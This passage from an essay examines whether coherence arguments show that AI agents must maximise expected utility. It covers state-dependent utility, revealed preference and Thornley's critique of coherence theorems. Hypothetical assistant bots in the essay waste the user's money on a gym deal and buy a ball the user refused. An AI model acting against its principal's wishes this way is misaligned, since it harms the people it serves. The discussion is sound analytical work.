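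The incoherent carrier never suffers the kind of certain loss that a money pump causes. On a rainy day they are better off than if they had left the umbrella behind. Their mistake is to give up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Over a hundred such days, they would lose 100 by carrying the umbrella and about 50 by leaving it, from roughly ten soakings at 5 each.

These calculations depend on how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how they rank the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which two people have the same credence in rain, 0.6. Both rank being dry without an umbrella first, being dry with one second, and being wet last. The first person gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. The second gives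 them 8, 4 and 2, so carrying it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Only the first person should take the umbrella. P therefore has to include preferences between lotteries, which show how strong the preferences between outcomes are.

The neighbour could learn more by watching more choices. Suppose the person has no umbrella of their own and rents one from a stand whose price changes from day to day, while their credence and their dislike of rain stay the same. If they will pay up to 1.5 and no more, the neighbour learns that p × c is 1.5. But however many prices the neighbour observes, they can't tell whether p is 0.3 and c is 5, p is 0.5 and c is 3, or p is 0.75 and c is 2.

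A bet on rain can reveal someone's credence if a dollar is worth as much to them in the rain as on a dry day. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain should then pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, however much they dislike getting wet. But if they would need the dollar for a taxi when it rained, they might pay more than 30 cents without thinking rain any more likely.

### State-dependent utility

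Economists and philosophers call this the problem of state-dependent utility. It affects the best-known attempt to derive an agent's beliefs from its choices, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. For Savage, a state is a way the world might be, such as rainy or dry, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. He starts with the agent's preferences between acts, without assuming that it has any credences, and shows that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent maximises expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities. An observer could then apparently work out the agent's credences by watching it choose.

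Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short derivation that shows why this fails. Let p be Savage's probabilities and u his utility function, and let f(s) be the outcome of act f in state s. Take any other probabilities q, as long as p and q both give every state a probability above zero. Then

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s)),

because q(s) cancels. The term p(s)/q(s) can be absorbed into the utility function, which then gives the same outcome different values in different states. Every act keeps the same expected utility, so the new probabilities and utilities fit exactly the same preferences as the old ones.

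Suppose someone is indifferent between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it stays dry, and likewise for every other pair of prizes. The obvious explanation is that they have credence 1/2 in rain, but they might instead have credence 1/3 in rain and value every prize twice as much when it rains. Both explanations predict the same choices between bets on the weather.

Nor would their choices differ after both heard a forecast that is twice as likely to be issued before rain as before dry weather. A credence in rain of 1/2 would rise to 2/3, and a credence of 1/3 would rise to 1/2. Both people would then value a dollar if it rains twice as much as a dollar if it stays dry. Their choices would differ if they learned something that affected only the value of money in the rain, such as that taxis would be free. The dollar if it rains would lose its extra value for someone who valued money more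 in the rain only because of taxi fares, but nothing would change for someone who never cared about taxis.

Savage's axioms exclude some forms of state dependence, such as preferring tea to coffee when it rains and coffee to tea when it is dry, but they allow everything to matter more in one state than in another. His uniqueness result holds only among utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state, and Baccelli points out that nothing in the agent's choices supports that restriction.

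Baccelli adapts an example with two currencies, here called dollars and euros. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if some event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. One euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars otherwise, so the trader is also indifferent between winning two euros if it happens and one euro if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value to the trader whether or not the event happens will infer that the trader's credence in the event is 1/2. An observer who assumes this about euros will infer 1/3. The trader's preferences don't determine which observer is right.

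One proposed solution relies on agents that can influence which state comes about, such as a student betting on their own exam result. The probabilities then differ between acts, so a single adjustment to the utilities may not compensate for all of them. Baccelli shows that if the probabilities vary enough, only one explanation remains, provided we rule out utilities whose dependence on the state changes from act to act.

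He adds that influence is not strictly necessary. Some agents that violate expected utility theory also use different probabilities for different acts, for example by judging each act by the worst of several probability estimates. Under the same proviso, we can sometimes infer their beliefs from their choices. The problem remains for an agent that maximises expected utility and can't affect the state. So we may be able to infer less about beliefs from a coherent agent's choices than from an incoherent agent's.

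Different sets of numbers can describe the same agent. If we multiply all of someone's credences by 10, their preferences stay the same, and Elliott's draft treats this as only a change of scale, like measuring a table in inches instead of metres. But when utility is state-dependent, he thinks two people can prefer the same acts and still differ psychologically, as do someone with credence 1/2 in rain and someone with credence 1/3 who values money more in the rain. In another paper, *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined, despite theorems like Savage's.

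This supports part of Shah's case, since an observer who sees only an agent's choices can explain them in many ways. But for the same reason, a good explanation of the choices may be wrong about the agent.

### Faults in preferences, credences and acts

A permitted triple has to satisfy separate requirements on preferences, credences and acts:

- **Preferences with one another.** They must obey axioms such as transitivity.
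- **Credences with one another.** They must obey the laws of probability, so a credence of 0.6 in rain requires a credence of 0.4 in no rain.
- **Acts with both.** The agent must choose what its preferences and credences recommend.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems concern only preferences and credences. Neither implies that an agent will do what it prefers.

The money pump links preferences to behaviour through a further assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states explicitly: if you find X at least as desirable as Y, you should be happy to trade Y for X. The fruit trader loses its three cents only because it acts on its preferences. If a trader had the same circular preferences but refused every swap out of habit, it would keep its apple and its money.

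Its preferences would still be faulty. No permitted triple contains a circle of preferences, so no change of policy could make this trader coherent. If it had to take one of an apple, a pear and a quince, it would prefer a different fruit whichever it took: the quince to the apple, the pear to the quince, and the apple to the pear. Its preferences have this fault even if it never has to choose.

Credences can also be faulty without affecting behaviour. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain won't lose 18 cents if they never bet, but their credences still add up to 1.2 instead of 1. By contrast, the person who carries an umbrella with a credence of 0.1 in rain and a cost of 5 may have consistent preferences and credences, and could become coherent just by leaving the umbrella at home.

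If preferences are just choices, acts always match them, and the requirement that they match rules nothing out. Grace's claim therefore depends on preferences being something more than choices. Okasha (2015) says in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers typically think they are, but this may not be true of a given machine.

### Assistant-Bot and Alex

Grace's more realistic example is an imaginary AI system called Assistant-Bot, which deals with a gym on your behalf. It first offers to buy you a membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes. Finally it accepts a discount of $1 a week that limits you to using the gym in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes you can't attend, when you could have used the gym all day for $5.

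An observer can find preferences that excuse this, and Grace suggests several. Some of them work better than others.

| What Assistant-Bot might care about | Does its behaviour fit? |
|---|---|
| Performing this exact sequence of actions | Yes |
| Agreeing to things | Yes |
| Continuing to talk to the gym's sales bot | Yes, if a refusal would have ended the conversation |
| Paying a price whose prime factors have a larger sum | No. The sum is 7 for a price of $7 but 2 + 3 = 5 for a price of $6, so it should have refused the discount |

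The last excuse fails, which illustrates Grace's point. Some preference will always fit the behaviour, but once we specify a preference, even a silly one, the behaviour may not fit it.

Grace then supposes that Assistant-Bot really wants you to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, but gives these preferences different strengths in different comparisons. Let m be the weekly value in dollars that it puts on the morning classes, and d the value it puts on other gym use outside the evenings. It paid $2 for the upgrade, so m must be at least 2. It gave up the classes and all other access outside the evenings for $1, so m + d must be at most 1. As long as the other access isn't a nuisance, d is at least 0 and no values satisfy both conditions.

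The sales bot could exploit this repeatedly by offering the basic all-day membership again for $5.50. Assistant-Bot should accept, since it prefers more hours and lower prices, and this offer beats the $6 deal on both. It then pays $2 more for the upgrade and accepts $1 off for evenings-only access, which brings the price to $6.50. The next basic membership costs $6, and every round adds 50 cents to your weekly bill.

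If Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, the same three actions are coherent. It is getting what it wants, even if you want a different assistant. You could start to tell the two possible bots apart by offering the same membership for $10. The bot that likes agreeing would accept, while a bot that wanted you to have more money would have a reason to refuse.

Both of Grace's examples depend on what the agent prefers, but her claim covers beliefs too. Suppose Assistant-Bot thinks the gym repeats the morning classes in the evening. It can then value the classes at $2 and the rest of the day at $1 without contradiction, because it doesn't think you miss the classes by taking the discount. It is wrong about the timetable, but its actions are coherent given what it believes, because coherence doesn't require beliefs to be true.

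Her other example is a creature called Alex, which twitches sporadically on the ground. Shah's construction gives a utility function that Alex maximises. Grace asks us to suppose that Alex also has actual preferences and beliefs, and that its preferences do not wholeheartedly favour this elaborate sequence of twitches.

Grace doesn't say what Alex wants instead, so suppose it wants only to reach some shade to its left. It believes that every left twitch brings it closer and every right twitch takes it further away, yet it keeps twitching in both directions. This Alex is incoherent, although the same movements would be coherent if it wanted exactly these twitches, or if it believed the shade was out of reach and so had no reason to favour either direction. If it noticed the conflict and could correct it, she argues, its behaviour would change, even though an observer could have found preferences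 and beliefs that made every twitch coherent.

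## Does an agent have preferences apart from its behaviour?

Alex can be incoherent only if wanting the shade is more than moving towards it. On a behavioural reading, an agent's preferences are whatever ranking fits its choices, so Alex prefers exactly the twitches it makes. On an internal reading, preferences are real features of the mechanism that produces an agent's choices, so its choices can fail to serve them. Grace needs the internal reading, but Richard Ngo objected in a comment under her post that she had not explained what it means.

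### Ngo's objection

Ngo agrees that a purely behavioural definition of expected utility maximisation is inadequate, because it applies to any agent. But he thinks Grace falls back on one in a footnote. There, Grace tentatively suggests that part of an agent's mechanism counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. If so, Ngo says, we still have to extract preferences from behaviour, and Shah's criticism applies again. He sympathises with Grace, because he thinks nobody knows enough about cognition to do much better. Grace also says that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser. Ngo's objection is that he doesn't know what this means, not that it is false, and he doubts that anyone else knows either.

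The footnote is less behavioural than Ngo suggests. It defines a part of the agent by what that part tends to do, and the agent as a whole may do something else. A car's brake is the part that tends to slow the wheels. If a driver presses the brake and the accelerator together, the car may hold a steady speed, but the brake still has an effect. Similarly, one mechanism in Alex might push it towards the shade while another cancels the push. We can find a car's brake because we know how cars are built, but Ngo is right that the footnote doesn't explain how to find such a part in an unfamiliar machine.

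Ngo compares utility to the "health points" in many games, where a character dies when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, for example that having more is always good. Those theorems wouldn't show that people have health points, even though people also die if they take too much damage. It wouldn't help to say that a person's health points are an internal feature, namely a tendency to die in a range of circumstances. Ngo admits that the analogy is exaggerated, but he worries that "utility", like "health points", makes an argument look more rigorous than it is.

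Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that health points for real people would be a great discovery, even if nobody had defined "damage". He imagined a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first do best by giving each patient a number. In his example, patients very probably die when their number reaches zero, and similar injuries take off similar amounts, so a bullet in the thigh takes five points off anyone.

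Ngo accepted that scoring health in points could help doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utility. But he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points, because they don't describe the cells, tissues and metabolic pathways its health depends on. He thought that understanding an AI's goals likewise requires talking about concepts, instincts and desires. Adam Shimi suggested keeping utility functions but using assumptions about cognition to limit which ones count. Ngo was doubtful because symbolic AI had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematics and failed badly, though he called the comparison loose.

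Kokotajlo's numbers would be useful because similar injuries do similar harm to different people. If a bullet in the thigh took five points from one person and ninety from another, with no pattern, the numbers would be of little use to doctors. Utility is useful only if something similar is true of the agent, such as that the same few preferences lie behind its choices in many situations. This may be true of a particular machine, but it doesn't follow from the coherence axioms. Grace also needs more detail than doctors setting priorities do, because she wants to predict how an agent will change once it notices a conflict.

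### Two parked cars

Grace anticipates the objection that preferences are usually defined by behaviour, and answers it with an example about groups. Two cars are parked in driveways, with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's outing. Both cars are doing the same thing, but we expect the first to stay and the second to drive off eventually, once the couple resolve their conflict. Grace concludes that it makes sense to talk about internal parts that are real and separate from behaviour.

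A behaviourist can reply that behaviour includes what the couples would do in situations that haven't arisen. If a neighbour told both couples about a beach at the foot of a mountain, the deadlocked couple would set off and the contented couple would stay where they are. The couples therefore have different policies, even though they have done the same thing so far. Shah's construction already takes the whole policy into account, so Grace's case doesn't refute him.

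However, the behavioural reading can't easily express that the second couple are in conflict. Shah's recipe also gives the second car a utility function, which is highest if the car sits in the driveway for an hour and then leaves. By that function, the hour wasn't wasted and the couple had nothing to resolve. An observer could predict everything the car does from this function, but only by already knowing the whole policy. A passer-by who looks through the window and hears the argument can predict that the car will leave, even if it has never left before. That is a good reason to care about what is inside an agent, whether or not we call it a preference.

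Grace's case also leaves open whether the deadlock is wasteful. Suppose each partner values their own outing at 10 and the other's at 0, so tossing a coin to choose the outing is worth 5 to each. If staying in the driveway is worth 4 to each, they should toss the coin. If staying is worth 6, both would rather stay, and the deadlock wastes nothing. The partners disagree just as much in either case, so internal conflict doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to change.

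The example is also easier than the case of a single agent, because each partner can say what they want. A machine may not have such clearly separate parts. Grace thinks the same point holds for single agents, since some physical mechanism produces their behaviour and its parts can conflict. She adds that humans often notice conflicts among their own preferences and try to resolve them, which suggests that humans, at least, have preferences separate from their behaviour.

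### Economists and philosophers on preference

Economists have held versions of the behavioural reading since the 1930s. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) recounts how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to remove utility from economics, mainly because people thought nobody could measure it. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that if a consumer's choices satisfy certain conditions, some utility function would produce the same demand for goods. Economists could then use utility functions to summarise choices and predict new ones, without saying anything about minds.

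Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the internal reading, which they call mentalism. They distinguish two claims that behaviourists tend to confuse, that choices are the only evidence economists should use and that choices are all that economic theories are about. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as archaeologists use pots as evidence of how people lived. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that a choice is evidence of something else.

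Their positive argument is that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories require, unless we have independent reasons to doubt them. Physicists believe in electrons on these grounds. The best theories of economic decisions include things that play the roles of preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally treat both as real. This argument is only as strong as the theories, and it doesn't automatically apply to a new kind of machine. If the best explanation of Alex's twitching were a random number generator wired to its motors, then by the same argument we should not attribute preferences to Alex.

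Dietrich and List are functionalists, or close to it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to the agent's inputs, other mental states and behaviour. A preference could then be a pattern of neurons in one agent and a data structure in another. In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Clarke argues that functionalist claims reduce to claims about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. If he is right, a functionalist and a behaviourist who considers an agent's whole policy may have little to disagree about. Grace would need a view on which preferences also depend on how the machine gets from input to output.

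The standard objection to the behavioural reading is that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the agent believes. Beck gives an example, taken from Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that economists need to consider mental states only when they describe the options. They would say that Sam chose what looked like avocado, and could still define preference in terms of choice.

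In a later paper, *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021), Thoma argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret preference behaviourally. In one of her examples, as Beck describes it, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit a consistent ranking to these choices, we have to describe the options in detail, as coffee on a quiet day or tea before a meeting. But the woman just likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to be calm, and there is little evidence that people form such detailed preferences before they choose. Beck rejects Thoma's argument because he thinks it rests on mistaken assumptions about what functionalists need to find in the mind.

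Thoma's example raises a problem for Grace even if Beck is right. The woman's desires are inside her and conflict before the meeting, yet she is coherent. The axioms apply to her overall ranking of the options, which weighs her desires against each other. To show that an agent is incoherent, we have to find inconsistent comparisons between options, not just conflicting desires.

Another objection is that a preference can't cause a choice if it is just a pattern in choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations need not give causes, and that we can also explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern. That may be enough for an economist who wants to describe how shoppers respond to prices. Grace has more need of a causal explanation, because she predicts that Alex's preferences will lead it to correct its behaviour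 and so break the old pattern.

Okasha argues that the internal reading is better when we use decision theory to describe agents, but that we need the behavioural one when we use it to say how agents ought to choose. Grace is making a prediction, so on his view the internal reading is the right one for her. But the coherence arguments she relies on were originally about how people ought to choose, so anyone who uses them for prediction has to check that they still work when preferences are internal.

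### What does a representation theorem prove?

A representation theorem shows that some credences and utilities fit an agent's coherent preferences, but what this tells us about the agent depends on what credences and utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, take preferences to be dispositions to behave, and ask whether these credences and utilities describe anything in the agent's mind. They say that their bank's cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

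They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but he keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his dispositions, so it gives him the same credences and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe his mind. The theorem proves that a possible maximiser would act as Holmes does, but not that Holmes is one.

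The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point by replacing a person's credence p with b = 9p + 1. A credence of 0.3 in rain becomes 3.7, and a credence of 0.7 in no rain becomes 7.3. These add up to 11, but certainty is now 10, so they break the laws of probability even after rescaling. Suppose the person subtracts 1 from each number before using it to weight the utilities. With the utilities from the first umbrella example, carrying the umbrella scores 2.7 × 7 + 6.3 × 8 = 69.3 and leaving it scores 6.3 × 10 = 63. Both scores are nine times the original expected utilities, so the person makes the same choice, and the same is true of every other choice. On the internal reading, a person who really had these beliefs and used this rule would differ from an ordinary maximiser, but we can't use the theorem to tell them apart.

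On the behavioural reading, Holmes's case is impossible. His utilities are just those the theorem derives from his preferences, so nothing else in his mind could contradict them. The theorem then proves that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms maximises expected utility, and no further evidence about their psychology is needed. But this conclusion is not very informative, because utility in this sense is, as Meacham and Weisberg put it, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Advice to maximise it is empty, since anyone who has such a utility function already does so.

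They illustrate this with people who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but won't make the same trip to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The saving is $10 either way. One can always say that these people get a special thrill from a large percentage discount. Psychologists usually look instead for what keeps people from pursuing what they want, which makes sense only if what people want is separate from what they choose.

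A representation theorem therefore adds little to the argument about AI. If an AI's preferences are just a description of its behaviour, the theorem proves that a coherent AI maximises expected utility, but this claim is nearly empty. If preferences are internal states, we need evidence about how the machine works to establish the claim.

### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't get this evidence just by watching the machine for long enough and choosing the simplest explanation. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation, and represents the person's goal. The planner p is the procedure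 that turns a goal into a policy, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy they actually follow.

Suppose someone carries an umbrella on cloudy days, except when they are late for work, and leaves it at home on clear days. The natural explanation is that they want to stay dry without carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, and that they forget things when they hurry. But the table shows three other pairs that produce the same behaviour.

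| Situation | What the person does | Fully rational: rewards for carrying, leaving | Anti-rational: rewards for carrying, leaving | Indifferent: rewards for carrying, leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Leaves it | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Cloudy, on time | Carries it | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cloudy, late | Leaves it | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The fully rational planner always takes the action with the highest reward. Its reward function is essentially Shah's, with 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so it implies that the person wanted to get wet on the way to work. The anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, and its reward function is the negative of the rational one, so it implies that the person always does what they least want to do. The indifferent planner has the policy built in and would produce it whatever the reward function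 was.

The method works for any goal. A desire to drown, for example, fits a policy if we pair it with a planner that outputs that policy whatever the goal. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy and environment. The observer doesn't know how rational the person is, and in that respect the problem is worse than the one about the umbrella carrier's credence and dislike of rain, where we assumed that the person was coherent.

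Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives us the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three strange pairs are barely more complex than the policy. A program for the fully rational pair can consist of a program for the policy, a few lines that give a reward of 1 for matching the policy, and a few more that pick the action with the highest reward. If the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long and these additions take 200 bits, the program for the fully rational pair is 1,000,200 bits long.

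We can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either. Suppose a chess player wants to win and usually finds good moves. If we reverse both the goal and the planner, we get a player who wants to lose and is terrible at it. Both players make the same moves, and the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is usually more complex than the strange ones. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include details like these. It would also depend on standards of rationality that vary between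 cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

The result does depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the sensible pair the shortest possible program, but one would already have to know which pair is sensible to design it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. This shows that we can't infer an agent's preferences from its policy without assuming something about how the agent works, but it doesn't show that the agent has no internal preferences.

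Looking inside an agent can help us work out what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. In the first case, her program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. In the second, it might estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. If we could read the program, we would seem to know what she wants.

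They warn that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If we rename the second program's estimate "chance that Bob has the better hand", the program still produces a low number when Bob is confident, and it still calls, but it now describes someone who wants money and thinks that confident players are bluffing. To decide between these descriptions, we would have to find out what the number tracks, for example by letting Alice see Bob's cards and checking whether the number rises or falls when his hand is bad. Evidence from inside the agent therefore also needs interpreting, though it can rule out explanations that her call alone leaves open.

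### What could an internal preference be?

A stored utility function is the clearest candidate for a preference that exists apart from behaviour, and some researchers probe language models for something like one. If a program assigns a number to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected value, we can point to the part that contains its preferences. But since a utility function is always consistent, any incoherence must be in the program's credences or its acts. For instance, it might run out of time and choose an action with lower expected utility than another available one. A stored function that plays no part in choosing actions wouldn't count as a preference.

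A program could instead contain the pairwise comparisons that Grace suggests, as rules for choosing between two options. Suppose the fruit trader's program has rules for choosing an apple over a pear, a pear over a quince and a quince over an apple. These rules break transitivity. They also help with Dreier and Ngo's problem of which differences between outcomes matter. If the rules refer only to the kind of fruit, the trader does not distinguish a quince it has just bought from one it has owned for a week. An observer can still describe the trader as wanting to hold each fruit in turn, but nothing in the program corresponds to that wish. If the program also has a rule for choosing more money over less, the trader has lost three cents by its own standards.

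The other axioms may have less to apply to. Rules about whole fruits don't cover a 30% chance of an apple, so they can't violate independence or continuity. If the trader has no rule for apples and figs, it may lack a preference between them, or it may never have needed a rule. A creature whose feelings about its options fluctuate may choose an apple today and a pear tomorrow. Before we can apply the axioms to it, we have to decide whether its preferences are its feelings of the moment or their average over time.

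Of the candidates, competing subsystems most resemble the couple in the car. Suppose the trader contains three parts that vote on every swap, each with a consistent ranking.

| Part | Favourite | Second choice | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apple | Pear | Quince |
| B | Pear | Quince | Apple |
| C | Quince | Apple | Pear |

Parts A and C outvote B to choose an apple over a pear. A and B choose a pear over a quince, and B and C choose a quince over an apple. The trader as a whole therefore goes round the same circle as before and can lose money in the same way. Each part satisfies the axioms, but the results of the votes violate them. To break the circle, the trader would have to overrule a majority of its parts on at least one pair of fruits, and the axioms don't determine which pair.

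## What would push an incoherent agent towards coherence?

Grace suggests three ways that incoherent agents might become more coherent or be replaced by agents that are. An agent might notice the problem and reform its own preferences. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, might favour more coherent agents. Or coherent agents might outcompete it. Grace treats coherence arguments as descriptions of incentives, so the incentives can have an effect even if nobody involved thinks about the arguments, just as a shop that sells everything below cost will close even if its owner knows no economics.

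All three routes depend on incoherence causing someone a loss, which it doesn't always do. The fruit trader that refuses every swap out of habit loses nothing. So the pressure is to avoid losses, and an agent may be able to do that without becoming coherent.

### Conditions for self-correction

AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent would roughly have to meet to reform itself. One is that it must be able to detect its incoherence. With a hundred kinds of fruit, there are 4,950 pairs to compare, and each preference in a circular set can look sensible by itself. A machine may not be able to inspect its own preferences at all.

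The likely loss must also be larger than the cost of preventing it. Suppose it would cost the trader a dollar to find and fix its circular preferences, and it loses three cents each time it trades round the circle. The repair saves money only if the trader would otherwise go round at least 34 times.

Next, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent. The agent could instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss amounts to a series of swaps that were each good. Finally, the agent must be able to change its preferences.

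Humans don't seem to meet these conditions reliably. Grace notes that people still break the axioms in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She is cautious about applying this to AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans that long. Humans may also have been under pressure to appear incoherent, for instance if hypocrisy benefits social animals.

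### Designers and competitors

The other two routes don't require the agent to notice anything. If Assistant-Bot wastes your money at the gym, you have a reason to fix it or replace it. But AI Impacts doubts that coherence is a separate motive here, because you want an assistant whose preferences match yours. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. You would want to change this AI even if it is perfectly coherent. You might also happily keep an incoherent assistant if its faults never caused you any loss.

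Competition becomes more important as coherent agents become more common. The forum post *Agency and Coherence* points out that coherent agents will look for incoherent ones to exploit, whereas inanimate surroundings contain traps only by accident. A fruit trader with circular preferences who buys from vending machines will trade in a circle only if the machines happen to offer the right swaps. A rival who has noticed the pattern will keep offering those swaps until the trader runs out of money.

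Grace concentrates on self-correction and expects the other routes to work similarly, though she says she hasn't thought them through. They differ at least in whose view of the loss counts. A designer or a rival can see that the trader has lost money, but it is less obvious that the trader should see this as a loss.

### Is the loss a loss to the agent?

In a footnote, Grace doubts whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, and she develops the doubt in a separate forum post. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But both swaps were fair by its own valuations. If $2 is as good as an apple, and an apple is as good as $1, then $2 is as good as $1, and the agent has lost nothing.

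The inconsistency spreads to the agent's other valuations. By repeating the two swaps 99 times, the agent can go from $100 to $1 without making a trade it objects to, so it is implicitly indifferent between those sums. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple and also two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can justify any valuation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace isn't sure, though, that every incoherence spreads this far. An agent that would make the two swaps only once, for example, could lose at most a dollar.

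One reply is that the agent needn't chain its valuations together. The argument that the dollar doesn't matter assumes that indifference is transitive, and this agent's indifference isn't. The agent prefers $2 to $1 when it compares them directly, which gives it a reason to refuse one of the swaps. It is indifferent to each swap on its own, so it has no reason to accept either. So the agent in Grace's example does seem to have a reason to reform.

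The reply works less well for the fruit trader, whose circular preferences are all strict. If it refuses to swap its apple for a quince, it keeps its money but goes without a fruit it prefers. Its preferences conflict, and nothing in them determines which should give way. Adam Bales describes a similar difficulty for an AI designing its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor's preferences consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C. From the AI's point of view, the successor is paying for the worse option, because the AI prefers C.

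Even an agent that wants to remove the conflict could do it in an unexpected way. A commenter under Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* observed that a money pump shows only that "something has to go". The agent could keep its circular preferences and stop objecting to paying for them, for example by deciding that it enjoys trading in a circle. Grace's agent could stop caring about money. It would then be indifferent between $1, $2 and an apple, which is coherent, and nobody could take anything from it that it valued.

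Grace points out that slightly incoherent people don't feel indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. This suggests that people usually go by the direct comparison between more money and less. But as she says, we would need to know why before assuming the same of an alien kind of mind.

Another commenter valued money pumps as arguments about engineering and survival, not about which preferences are allowed. If money buys electricity and computing time, an agent that keeps losing money will have less of both, whatever it thinks about the loss. This answers Grace's puzzle only by switching from self-correction to the other two routes. Those routes depend on losses that actually happen, whereas a philosopher judging rationality can count losses that are merely possible. Gustafsson says it doesn't matter whether an agent is likely ever to meet a money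 pump, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. But someone predicting how an AI will change has to consider how likely such an encounter is.

### Thornley's argument that there are no coherence theorems

So far we have assumed that an agent must become coherent to be safe from losses. In 2023, the philosopher Thornley argued that no theorem shows this. He went through the coherence theorems that writers on AI often cite for this claim and found that none of them proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies.

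| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, and a similar theorem by Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Credences that break the laws of probability can lead an agent to accept bets with a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
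| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some credences that rule nothing out | Any reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Wald's theorem comes closest, but it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the four axioms. Thornley also traces the claim about AI to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says overlooks completeness.

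Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem about an agent that can always state what it would pay to move from one situation to another. If no series of moves that returns the agent to its starting point can make it pay more than it receives, then its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that ruling out cyclic preferences falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah also acknowledged that an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences.

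By the end, they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into ordinary English. The completeness assumption matters a lot, because an agent without complete preferences can apparently avoid the losses.

### Incomplete preferences

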